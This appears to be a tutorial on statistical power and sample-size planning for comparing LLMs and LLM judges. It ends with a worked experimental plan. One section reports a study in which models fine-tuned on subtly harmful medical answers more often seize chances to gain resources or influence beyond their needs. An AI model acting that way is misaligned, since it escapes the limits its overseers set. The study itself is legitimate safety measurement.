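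A researcher with only a few model sizes can still test whether those particular models' scores form a U. The researcher uses half of the questions to find the lowest-scoring size, then uses paired comparisons on the other half to test whether that model scores lower than both the smallest and the largest. If it does, the three models form a U on that task, but models of the same sizes from another family might not.

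## How many questions a comparison needs

A paired comparison needs enough questions to tell a real gap from luck. Suppose a small judge agrees with experts on 70% of 200 arguments and a large judge on 73%. The large judge leads by only six arguments, and a different set of 200 might have put the small judge ahead. More questions make the comparison between these two judges more precise, but they can't show whether other models of the same sizes would differ in the same way.

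### Question noise and answer noise

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two kinds of noise. Question noise comes from the choice of questions, since another equally good set might have suited one model better. Answer noise is the variance between a model's repeated answers to the same question, the same variance that Hägele and colleagues separated from bias. The two variances add up to the total variance. Averaging several answers to each question reduces answer noise but not question noise.

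Wang measured both kinds of noise in over 100,000 comparisons between pairs of models. When both models answered the same questions, answer noise was usually larger than question noise, so averaging repeated answers made much smaller gaps detectable. The table shows how large the accuracy gap between two typical models must be to be significant on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, when their accuracy is near 50%.

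| Analysis | One answer per question | Many answers, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired (compares only the two total scores) | 11 points | 8 points |
| Paired (compares the models question by question) | 8 points | 2 to 4 points |

This pattern may not hold for judges, because all of Wang's data come from tests with correct answers. The Qwen3 judges, for example, would gain little from averaging, because they repeat nearly all their errors. The pattern also depends on the sampling temperature. On CRUXEval, another programming test, answer noise was larger than question noise at a temperature of 0.8 but smaller at 0.2. A small pilot with repeated answers can show whether repeats are worth paying for.

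Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to make answers more repeatable. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the test. Question noise then has a variance of 1/12 and answer noise 1/6. At a temperature of 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so each chance becomes 0 or 1. This removes answer noise but raises the variance of question noise to 1/4, and repeats can no longer reduce the total. If a judge's verdict is a single token, researchers can remove answer noise without changing the temperature by scoring the probability the judge gives to the correct verdict.

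### The paired standard error

Let d be the first model's score on a question minus the second model's. The average of d over n questions is the gap between the models, and its standard error is:

standard error = √(variance of d / n)

If both models' scores have variance v and a correlation of r across questions, then:

variance of d = v + v − 2rv = 2v(1 − r)

An unpaired comparison leaves out the correlation r and uses 2v. Models tend to get the same questions wrong, so r is usually positive and pairing makes the comparison more precise without adding questions. A correlation of 0.5 halves the variance and therefore the number of questions needed. Miller puts this reduction at a third because of an arithmetic error. Correcting it lowers the number of questions in Miller's example from 969 to about 730.

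Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, checked the gain from pairing on real data, in 40 comparisons between open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Pairing reduced the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15.

### From a gap to a number of questions

When every answer is either right or wrong, d is 1 or −1 on questions that only one model gets right, and 0 on the rest. The average of d² is therefore D, the share of questions that only one model gets right. If the true gap is δ, the variance of d is D − δ².

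A gap is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Measured gaps vary around the true gap, so for 80% of experiments to reach that threshold, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors away, or 2.80 in total. Solving for n gives:

n = 2.80² × (D − δ²) / δ² = 7.85 × (D − δ²) / δ²

Detecting a 3-point gap between models that disagree on 20% of questions takes 7.85 × (0.20 − 0.03²) / 0.03², or about 1,740 questions. In an unpaired comparison with accuracies near 70%, each model's variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the comparison takes 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.21) / 0.03², or about 3,660 questions per model.

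| True gap | Paired, D = 10% | Paired, D = 20% | Paired, D = 30% | Unpaired, per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,950 | 3,920 | 5,880 | 8,240 |
| 3 points | 860 | 1,740 | 2,610 | 3,660 |
| 5 points | 310 | 620 | 930 | 1,320 |

A disagreement of 20% is a reasonable first guess. Wang found that on most tests, the variance of the difference between two models of similar accuracy p is close to p(1 − p), which is 0.21 when p is 70%. The sample-size formula also works on real data. For three pairs of models, Kotawala repeatedly drew the number of questions it gave and detected the gap in 80% to 83% of the samples.

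Testing several gaps at once requires more questions. At the strictest threshold that Yang and colleagues applied to their 18 comparisons, the multiplier is 14.7 instead of 7.85, which nearly doubles the number needed.

### What 200 expert-rated items can detect

Many sets of expert judgements are small. With 200 items and one verdict per item from each judge, the smallest accuracy gap a paired test can detect with 80% power is 6.1 points if the judges disagree on 10% of items, 8.7 points at 20% and 10.6 points at 30%. For an unpaired test at accuracies near 70%, the smallest detectable gap is 12.8 points.

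Repeated answers help if much of the disagreement comes from answers that vary between attempts. Suppose the judges disagree on 20% of items and this variation causes half of that disagreement. Averaging five answers per item then lowers the smallest detectable gap from 8.7 to 6.7 points, but no number of repeats can lower it below about 6.1.

For ratings on a continuous scale, the researcher can compare how far each judge's rating is from the expert's. With 200 items, the smallest detectable difference in the two judges' average error is 2.80/√200, or about a fifth, of the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences in error. If that standard deviation is 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, the smallest detectable difference is 0.03.

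### Questions that share a text

These calculations assume that the questions are independent. In LMCA, many of the expert-rated arguments attack the same position, so a judge that misreads one position may misjudge several arguments. Clustered standard errors allow for this. The researcher subtracts the average gap from each d, adds up the results within each text, and then calculates:

clustered standard error = √(sum of the squared text totals) / n

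If the results within a text are unrelated, they tend to cancel when summed, and the clustered standard error is close to the ordinary one. If they are positively correlated, the sums grow and so does the standard error. In Miller's tests of single Anthropic models, clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on one reading test, but only from 0.46 to 0.51 on another.

For planning, the researcher can multiply the number of questions by the design effect:

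design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of questions per text, and ρ is the correlation between values of d from the same text. With five arguments per text and a ρ of 0.25, the design effect is 2. The 200 items are then equivalent to 100 independent ones, and the detectable gap at 20% disagreement rises from 8.7 to about 12 points.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) shows that a single model's score can vary much more when several problems come from the same template. A small mathematics model answered 100 problems generated from templates. Its score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each.

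Adjusting the error bars afterwards works badly when there are few sources. Qiu calculated 95% intervals by resampling whole templates, but with ten templates the intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time. Estimating ρ from earlier results that cover more sources worked better.

Pairing can cancel some of the effect of clustering, because a hard text often lowers both models' scores. Kotawala compared neighbouring models among the top ten on MMLU-Pro and grouped the questions into 14 subjects. The median ρ for the difference between models was 0.001. But with about 860 questions per subject, even a small correlation can greatly increase the number of questions needed. One pair had a ρ of 0.036, which raised that number from 433 to 13,621.

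### Small sets and normal approximations

The formulas also rely on the central limit theorem, under which an average over many independent questions is nearly normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this assumption on simulated results with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and less often with smaller sets. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the questions, were also too narrow.

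The failure is most obvious when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. If a judge gets 20 out of 20 questions right, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which implies that the judge could never make a mistake. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely. Both put the lower limit at about 84% in this example.

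A paired comparison can have much less useful data than its number of questions suggests. If two judges disagree on 20% of 200 questions, McNemar's test uses only those 40. The exact version of the test calculates how often a fair coin would split the 40 at least as unevenly. For significance at the 5% level, one judge needs to win at least 27 to 13, which is a lead of 7 percentage points over all 200 questions. The exact test is slightly conservative. In Kotawala's simulations with 500 questions, its median power was 76% when the formula predicted 80%, so a researcher who plans to use it should add some questions.

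When two AI models answer the same small set of questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model that estimates the correlation between the two sets of answers. For questions clustered by shared text, they use a Bayesian model that gives each text its own success rate. This was the only method they compared on clustered questions that gave accurate intervals at every sample size.

### Whether a benchmark can resolve a gap

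Kotawala proposes that leaderboards report a resolution ratio beside each gap:

q = N / N*

A gap between two models is unresolved if the benchmark has fewer questions than are needed to detect a gap of that size with 80% power. Of the 40 comparisons between open models, 11 were unresolved, including all seven with gaps of up to 2 points but none with gaps above 5 points. On MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, 4 of the 9 gaps between adjacent models in the top ten were unresolved. Allowing for clustering by subject raised this to 6.

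A gap between two models can be statistically significant even when the benchmark has too few questions to detect a gap of that size reliably. Gemma 7B led Llama 3 8B by 0.46 points on the 10,042 questions of HellaSwag, with a p-value of 0.049 by one standard test and 0.054 by another. Reliably detecting a gap that small would take about 20,000 questions.

As Kotawala acknowledges, the ratio adds no evidence beyond the p-value, because q is 1 exactly when the observed gap is 2.80 standard errors. Kotawala also warns against using power calculated from the observed gap to argue that a ranking is true or false. A test whose result falls exactly at the 5% threshold always appears to have 50% power, whatever its size, and a lucky result makes a weak test look strong. It is better to decide before the experiment which gap would matter in practice, and then check whether the test could detect it.

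With LLMBar's 419 pairs, 20% disagreement and the strictest of Yang and colleagues' thresholds, the smallest detectable gap is about 8 points. The Qwen3 judges gained six points in total between 4 and 32 billion parameters, so the lack of a significant gain is weak evidence that size had stopped helping. *JudgeSense* has a similar problem. On the preference task, 13 of its 20 usable prompt-sensitivity scores were smaller than the smallest effect the test could reliably detect, so those scores don't show that the true effect is small.

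To show that two judges are about equally good, a researcher needs a narrow interval around the gap between their scores. If the judges score the same on 200 items but disagree on 20% of them, the 95% interval for the gap still runs from −6.2 to +6.2 points, so either judge could be 3 points better.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose each model can give B answers in total, and the researcher asks every question K times. There are then B/K questions, and the variance of the gap is:

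(K × question variance + answer variance) / B

This is smallest when K is 1, so new questions are better than repeats if the two cost the same. Wang's result is consistent with this because it concerns repeats on a fixed set of questions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compared ways to divide the same number of calls on MMLU. Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using new questions first and then new prompt wordings.

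Repeats make more sense when each question needs an expert's rating. The best number of answers per question is:

K = √((answer variance / question variance) × (cost of a new item / cost of one more answer from both models))

If an expert rating costs $20, another answer from both judges costs 5 cents, and the answer variance equals the question variance, the best K is 20. If the answer variance is only a tenth of the question variance, about six answers are enough.

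Some questions need more repeats than others. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, divided 1,100 answers per model between new programming tasks and repeats, and got a median interval 30.6% narrower than with uniform random sampling. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a method that stops repeating a question once its estimate is precise enough. In a test with 200 items and ten planned repeats of each, the method removed 57% to 97% of the trials without changing the overall conclusions. The savings depend on the original plan, and this one had many repeats to cut.

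Expert ratings involve a similar choice between more items and more raters per item. Suppose experts label which of two answers is better, and each label has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. Wrong labels reduce the measured gap between two judges to 80% of its true size. A majority vote of three experts is wrong only 2.8% of the time and preserves 94% of the gap. With 600 ratings and judges that disagree on 20% of items, the researcher can detect these true gaps:

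| Use of 600 ratings | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|
| 600 items, one expert each | 6.4 points |
| 200 items, three experts each | 9.2 points |

Using more items is better here, although each label is less reliable. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) also found in simulations that spreading labels across more items beat concentrating them on fewer at all 15 budgets tested, though its goal was to predict raters' labels rather than to compare judges.

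The calculation changes if finding and checking a new item costs more than another rating, or if each expert has consistent habits, such as marking harshly. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for raters' habits raised the best number of raters per item from 9 to 20 on a dataset of toxic comments.

A sensible compromise with 600 ratings is to divide 500 items among several experts, with one rating per item, and use the other 100 ratings for second opinions on a random 100 of those items. The second opinions show how noisy the labels are, and dividing the items keeps one expert's habits from affecting the whole set.

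## How many models a trend needs

If four judges answer a million questions, the researcher knows their scores almost exactly but still has only four points on the graph. A trend over scale is a claim about models, including ones nobody has tested, so neither more questions nor repeated runs can make up for too few models. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) points out that runs of one model with one prompt show how random its responses are, not how much the members of a population differ.

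### Four sizes in perfect order

The simplest test of a trend uses only the order of the scores. If size had nothing to do with judgement, every order of k models would be equally likely. There are k! possible orders, and only two are perfect, one rising and one falling. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore:

p = 2 / k!

| Sizes | Possible orders | Smallest possible p |
|---|---|---|
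| 3 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 24 | 0.083 |
| 5 | 120 | 0.017 |
| 6 | 720 | 0.003 |

The four Qwen3 judges can't reach the 5% level on this test, even if they line up perfectly on every benchmark.

Merrill and colleagues give the same formula but misapply it to their five Anthropic models. They describe the p-value of 0.13 as the lowest that five models allow, but the formula gives a minimum of 0.017, or 0.033 here because two of the models have the same capability index. The result would have been significant if the five models had been in perfect order, but they weren't.

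### How steep the slope has to be

Fitting a straight line uses the size of the gaps as well as their order. Let x be the logarithm (base 10) of the number of parameters, so that the slope b is the gain in percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. Each model's measured score is then:

score = a + b × x + u + e

The term u is the model's own distance from the line, caused for example by its seed or a quirk of its training, and it has variance σ²_model. The term e is noise from the choice of questions, with variance σ²_question/n for n questions. The usual estimate of the slope is a weighted sum of the scores:

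estimated b = Σ(x − x̄) × score / Σ(x − x̄)²

Each score has the weight (x − x̄) / Σ(x − x̄)². The variance of a sum of independent terms is the sum of their variances, each multiplied by its squared weight, and these squared weights add up to 1 / Σ(x − x̄)². This gives:

variance of the slope = (σ²_model + σ²_question/n) / Σ(x − x̄)²

Adding questions shrinks only the second term in the numerator. Adding models, or spacing them further apart in size, increases the denominator and so reduces the effect of both terms.

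For models with 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the values of x are 0.23, 0.60, 1.15 and 1.51, and Σ(x − x̄)² is 0.96. If the models scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 2 points and question noise is negligible, the standard error of the slope is 2/√0.96, or about 2.04 points.

If the researcher estimates the scatter from the same four data points, only two degrees of freedom remain, so the slope must be at least 4.30 standard errors from zero to be significant. That is 8.8 points per tenfold increase in scale, or a gain of about 11 points between the smallest and largest judge. If the researcher already knows the scatter from repeated training runs, 1.96 standard errors are enough, or about 4 points per tenfold increase.

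The next table adds question noise. Questions that are hard for every model lower all the scores together without changing the trend's slope, so only the noise specific to each model matters. If any two judges disagree on 20% of questions, σ²_question is about 0.10.

| Questions | Slope needed, scatter estimated | Slope needed, scatter known |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 13.2 points | 6.0 points |
| 1,000 | 9.8 points | 4.5 points |
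| 10,000 | 8.9 points | 4.0 points |
| Unlimited | 8.8 points | 4.0 points |

These are thresholds for significance. For an 80% chance of passing them with unlimited questions, the true slope has to be about 11.5 points if the scatter is estimated and 5.7 points if it is known.

The lower figures are rarely available. Alibaba hasn't published repeated runs of the Qwen3 models. Runs that differ only in their seed also wouldn't show the effect of other things that can move a model off the trend line, such as the different post-training of the 32-billion-parameter judge.

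Adding the other two dense Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, is far more effective. It doubles Σ(x − x̄)² to 1.97 and leaves four degrees of freedom, so the slope needed when scatter is estimated falls from 8.8 to 4.0 points, a reduction that no number of extra questions could achieve.

### How many models a panel needs

For a panel, the researcher can plan with a formula for correlations. The function atanh, also called Fisher's transformation, turns a correlation r into a number with a standard error of about 1/√(N − 3), where N is the number of independent models. Detecting a true correlation of r with 80% power therefore takes:

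N = (2.80 / atanh r)² + 3

For a correlation of 0.42, the size of the long-range forecasting result, atanh r is 0.448 and N is about 42.

| True correlation | Independent models needed |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 85 |
| 0.42 | 42 |
| 0.5 | 29 |
| 0.7 | 14 |

Rank correlations need slightly more models. With 28 independent models, a true correlation of 0.42 would reach significance only about 61% of the time. A study with another panel of that size could easily miss the trend that Merrill and colleagues found, so failing to find it would be weak evidence against it.

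### When related models count for less

Released models are not independent, and the best-known measure of this comes from voting. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine judges from seven model families label the relationship between pairs of sentences. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. The effective number of independent votes from k judges with an average error correlation of φ is:

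effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

For the nine judges, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families.

It would be a mistake to conclude that nine models count as two in a trend. These correlations describe errors on individual items, and an item that fools every judge lowers all their scores without changing the slope. What matters for a trend is whether related models lie on the same side of the line. If each developer has m models, the variance of the slope is multiplied by approximately:

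design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ_size × ρ_line

Here ρ_line is the correlation between related models' distances from the line, and ρ_size measures how similar their sizes are. Suppose seven developers have four models each and ρ_line is 0.5. If each developer's four models are all about the same size, ρ_size is close to 1 and the design effect is 2.5, so the 28 models give about as much information about the slope as 11 independent ones. If every developer offers the same four sizes, ρ_size is −1/3 and the design effect is 0.5. Related models then make the slope estimate more precise, because whatever they share cancels out when the researcher compares them.

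Keeping only one model per release is therefore a good check in a panel but a poor way to study size. When Merrill and colleagues did this, they counted GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano as one release, although these three are among the more useful models for studying size. They also tried keeping one model per developer. The correlation in the strategy game strengthened from −0.42 to −0.54 but was no longer significant (p = 0.22), because with seven models a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be significant.

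Related models can also share a slope. One developer's recipe may work unusually well at large sizes, and testing more of that developer's models won't show whether other recipes do the same. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) allows for this by letting unobserved features change how each family responds to size. Estimating these differences takes a lot of data. *Sloth* (2024) covers 30 families and gives each its own starting level, but couldn't also fit a separate slope for each.

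For a claim about size in general, the safest approach is to treat each developer as one observation. *JudgeSense* does something similar when it averages the effect of rewording over judges. Its 25 judges come from only eight developers, and seven of the judges come from the same one. The paper clusters its standard errors by developer and bases the degrees of freedom on the number of developers. The resulting standard errors were 1.4 to 1.6 times as large as they would have been if the judges were treated as independent. Assuming independence would have made the effect appear clearly larger than the 0.02 limit on all four tasks instead of two.

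### Mixed models

A mixed model can handle questions, prompts and related models in one analysis. It divides the influences on a score into fixed and random effects. A fixed effect describes something the researcher wants to estimate for its own sake, such as the slope. A random effect treats the tested items as a sample from a larger population, so the margin of error allows for a different sample. For a size trend, a suitable model is:

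score = a + b × log(size) + model + question + prompt + (model × question) + (model × prompt) + noise

Everything after the slope term is random. The terms in brackets are interactions between a model and a question or prompt. With V prompts, the variance of the slope becomes:

(σ²_model + σ²_model×question/n + σ²_model×prompt/V) / Σ(x − x̄)²

Prompt difficulty that affects every model equally cancels out of the comparison if all models receive the same prompts. Messing's simulations show that when an analysis omits variation from prompts and judges, adding items makes its 95% intervals contain the true value less often. This happens because the intervals narrow while the omitted variation stays the same.

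*New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which covers all similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A researcher studying a trend similarly has to decide whether it describes only the models tested or all similar models.

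Published mixed-model analyses often treat the AI models as fixed effects, which is the wrong choice for estimating a trend. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, treats questions as random and models as fixed. Messing treats questions and prompts as random but keeps models fixed, arguing that researchers usually choose judges deliberately and don't want to generalise to other models. That suits a company choosing among products. But if a researcher calculates a slope from such an analysis, σ²_model drops out of the formula, and four models with thousands of questions will seem to give a very precise trend.

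Leaving out the question effect causes the opposite problem by making standard errors too large. Mandujano Reyes compared six models of about 7 billion parameters on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro. With a random effect only for each question's subject, the standard error of a difference between two models was 1.57 points. Adding a random effect for each question lowered it to 1.30, because the analysis could then compare the models' answers to the same question.

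Mixed-model software is also less reliable with small samples. In one of Mandujano Reyes's simulations, the program estimated the variation between groups of questions as exactly zero, so it fitted the data as if there were no groups. The same could happen with the variation between four or five models. A simple check is to average each model's scores, fit the line to those few points, and see whether the margin of error is similar.

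### Correcting for many tests

Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models and compared all six pairs. Without correction, at least one pair differed significantly in 19% of the simulations. The Bonferroni correction, which here meant dividing the 5% threshold by six, reduced this to 4%. In the real comparison of six models, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and 3 after it.

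A slope requires only one test per task, however many models there are, but testing several tasks still requires a correction for multiple comparisons. With four tasks, the strictest threshold under Holm's correction is 0.05/4 = 0.0125. A rank test on five model sizes gives p = 0.017 per task even if the sizes are in perfect order on all four tasks, so none of the results would be significant. The rank test needs at least six sizes to meet this threshold.

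Researchers exploring many results at once often use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. They sort the m p-values from smallest to largest and find the last one that is no greater than its position divided by m, times the share of false positives they accept. That result and all those before it count as significant. In *JudgeSense*, 68 of the 87 usable scores passed with an accepted share of 10%. The paper treats these results as exploratory and bases its main conclusions on four tests, one per task.

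### Showing that there is no trend

A slope that isn't significant may still be large. To support a claim of no trend, a researcher must choose the smallest slope that would matter, in either direction, and show that the true slope is probably smaller. The usual method is an equivalence test, which succeeds if the 90% confidence interval for the slope lies entirely between the negative and positive values of that smallest slope. The interval is 90% because the method tests each side separately at the 5% level.

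Experiments with few models do badly on this test. With the four Qwen3 judges and a scatter of 2 points, the 90% interval extends about 6.0 points on either side of the estimate, so even an estimate of exactly zero can't rule out a slope of 5 points per tenfold increase. With all six dense sizes, the interval narrows to 3.0 points on either side.

The researcher should choose the bound before seeing any results, because afterwards they can always find one wide enough for the test to pass. Kaplan did this in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), a study of cheaper ways to run a model. A judge rated answers to 220 prompts on a scale from 1 to 7, and Kaplan had decided beforehand that a difference of less than 0.3 points was too small to matter. Storing the model's parameters with 4 bits each instead of 16 passed the equivalence test.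 At 3 bits, the ratings fell by 0.5 points on English prose and 1.1 on mathematics problems with several steps.

*JudgeSense* is a useful warning about when to settle an analysis plan. It fixed its main measure before the full experiment, but added the correction for multiple tests about 70 minutes after recording the first judge's full results. The paper discloses this and doesn't describe the later decisions as preregistered.

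### Null tests and positive controls

An experiment that finds no trend may be unable to detect one. Two checks help rule this out. A null test measures a difference that must be zero, and a positive control measures a difference the researcher knows exists.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, used both in October to study whether further training makes a model behave worse. One measure was how often a model turned down chances to gain more resources or influence than it needed. It was based on 30 questions, each in six wordings. Kaplan treated the questions, not the 180 wordings, as the independent units.

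For the null test, each of 40 model set-ups answered everything twice. The two sets of answers differed significantly in 2 of the 40 cases, the 5% expected by chance.

For the positive control, Kaplan trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical answers and chose what share of them would be subtly harmful. The table shows how much less often each copy turned down such chances than a copy trained only on correct answers did.

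| Harmful share of the training answers | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.7 points | 0.0 points |
| 50% | 15.0 points | 0.9 points |
| 75% | 30.4 points | 1.2 points |
| 100% | 42.9 points | 12.1 points |

The copy trained on 75% harmful answers was equivalent to the original within 3 points when reasoning was on, but 30 points worse when it was off. An equivalence result therefore holds only for the settings tested, and a positive control is informative only if it uses the same settings as the main test.

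This null result has two further weaknesses. Kaplan didn't fix the 5-point reference range in advance, whereas the earlier study had fixed its bound beforehand. Readings of one unchanged model varied by up to about 3 points between servers, and the interval doesn't include that variation.

Both of Kaplan's studies compare versions of particular models, so adding questions is enough to make their results precise. In a study of model size, having each model answer the questions twice tests only for noise in the answers. A null test for variation between models would compare two training runs of the same size and recipe, which is possible with PolyPythias but not with Qwen3.

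### A complete plan for the running example

The researcher in the running example has four Qwen3 judges, and the largest agrees most often with experts about arguments. Testing whether size explains this requires more model families and more sizes. The following plan would use released models to run that test.

| Part of the plan | Decision |
|---|---|
| Question | Within model families, does agreement with experts about which of two arguments is stronger rise with the number of parameters? |
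| Models | Qwen3 (0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion), Gemma 3 (1, 4, 12 and 27), OLMo 2 (1, 7, 13 and 32), EuroLLM (1.7, 9 and 22), Falcon 3 (1, 3 and 7) |
| Items | 500 pairs of arguments, two pairs about each of 250 positions, with one expert verdict per pair and a second for 100 of them |
| Prompts | 12 wordings, some with a rubric; each pair gets one at random, the same for every model, and appears in both orders |
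| Missing verdicts | The prompt allows only "A" or "B"; a refusal or unreadable reply scores half a point, like a coin flip, and the researcher reports both rates |
| Main analysis | One slope per family, then a t-test on the five slopes |
| Smallest slope that matters | 5 points per tenfold increase in size |

The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge is also tested but is excluded from the slope calculation because its post-training is different. Including it brings the total to 20 models and 20,000 calls. Qwen3 runs with reasoning off in the main test, to match families that have no reasoning mode, and with reasoning on in a separate test.

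The power calculation starts with the variance of each model's score around its family's line, in squared percentage points. Scatter between models with a standard deviation of 2 points adds 4. If judges disagree on 20% of pairs, using 500 pairs adds 2, which a design effect of 1.25 for pairs about the same position raises to 2.5. If the gap between two models varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 6 points, each model's share of that variance is 18, and averaging over 12 prompts reduces it to 1.5. The total variance is therefore 4 + 2.5 + 1.5 = 8.

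The variance of each family's slope is 8 divided by that family's Σ(x − x̄)². If the true slopes also vary between families with a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of the average slope is about 1.7 points. With five families, the test has four degrees of freedom.

| Design | Standard error | Slope needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| 500 pairs, five families | 1.7 points | 4.8 points |
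| 1,000 pairs, five families | 1.6 points | 4.5 points |
| 500 pairs, ten similar families | 1.2 points | 2.8 points |

With five families, the true average slope must be about 6.5 points to give an 80% chance of detecting it. If the true slope is zero, the equivalence test succeeds just over half the time, compared with over 90% for ten families. A researcher who expects a flat trend should therefore look for more families before paying for more expert verdicts.

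Before calculating any slopes, the researcher runs three checks:

- **Null test.** Every model judges 100 of the pairs twice at the same settings. About one model in 20 should show a significant difference.
- **Positive control.** The Qwen3 judges with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters take LLMBar, where the larger one should lead by roughly 16 points. If it doesn't, something is probably wrong with the prompts or the scoring.
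- **Known slope.** The researcher copies the verdicts of a judge that is right 75% of the time and replaces 20% of them with coin flips, which should lower its accuracy to 70%. Labelling the altered copy as ten times smaller creates a slope of 5 points, which the analysis program should recover.

The researcher writes down in advance what each result will mean.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The 95% interval for the average slope is above zero | Judgement improves with size in families like these |
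| The 95% interval is below zero | Judgement gets worse with size |
| The 90% interval is between −5 and +5 | Any trend is too small to matter |
| None of these | The experiment can't decide |

The first and third results can occur together, in which case the trend is real but small.

A rising slope would be weaker evidence that judgement improves with model size if it disappeared when the smallest model in each family was excluded, since it would then show only that very small models judge badly. It would also be weaker evidence if it changed direction when missing verdicts were all counted as right or all counted as wrong. It would be stronger evidence if the base versions of the same models also improved with size, because post-training couldn't then explain the whole trend.

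The researcher can then consider why the 32-billion-parameter judge led the original four. If its score lies close to the line through the five smaller Qwen3 models, and the average slope across families is clearly positive, size is a reasonable explanation. If its score lies far above a nearly flat line, its different post-training is the more likely reason.
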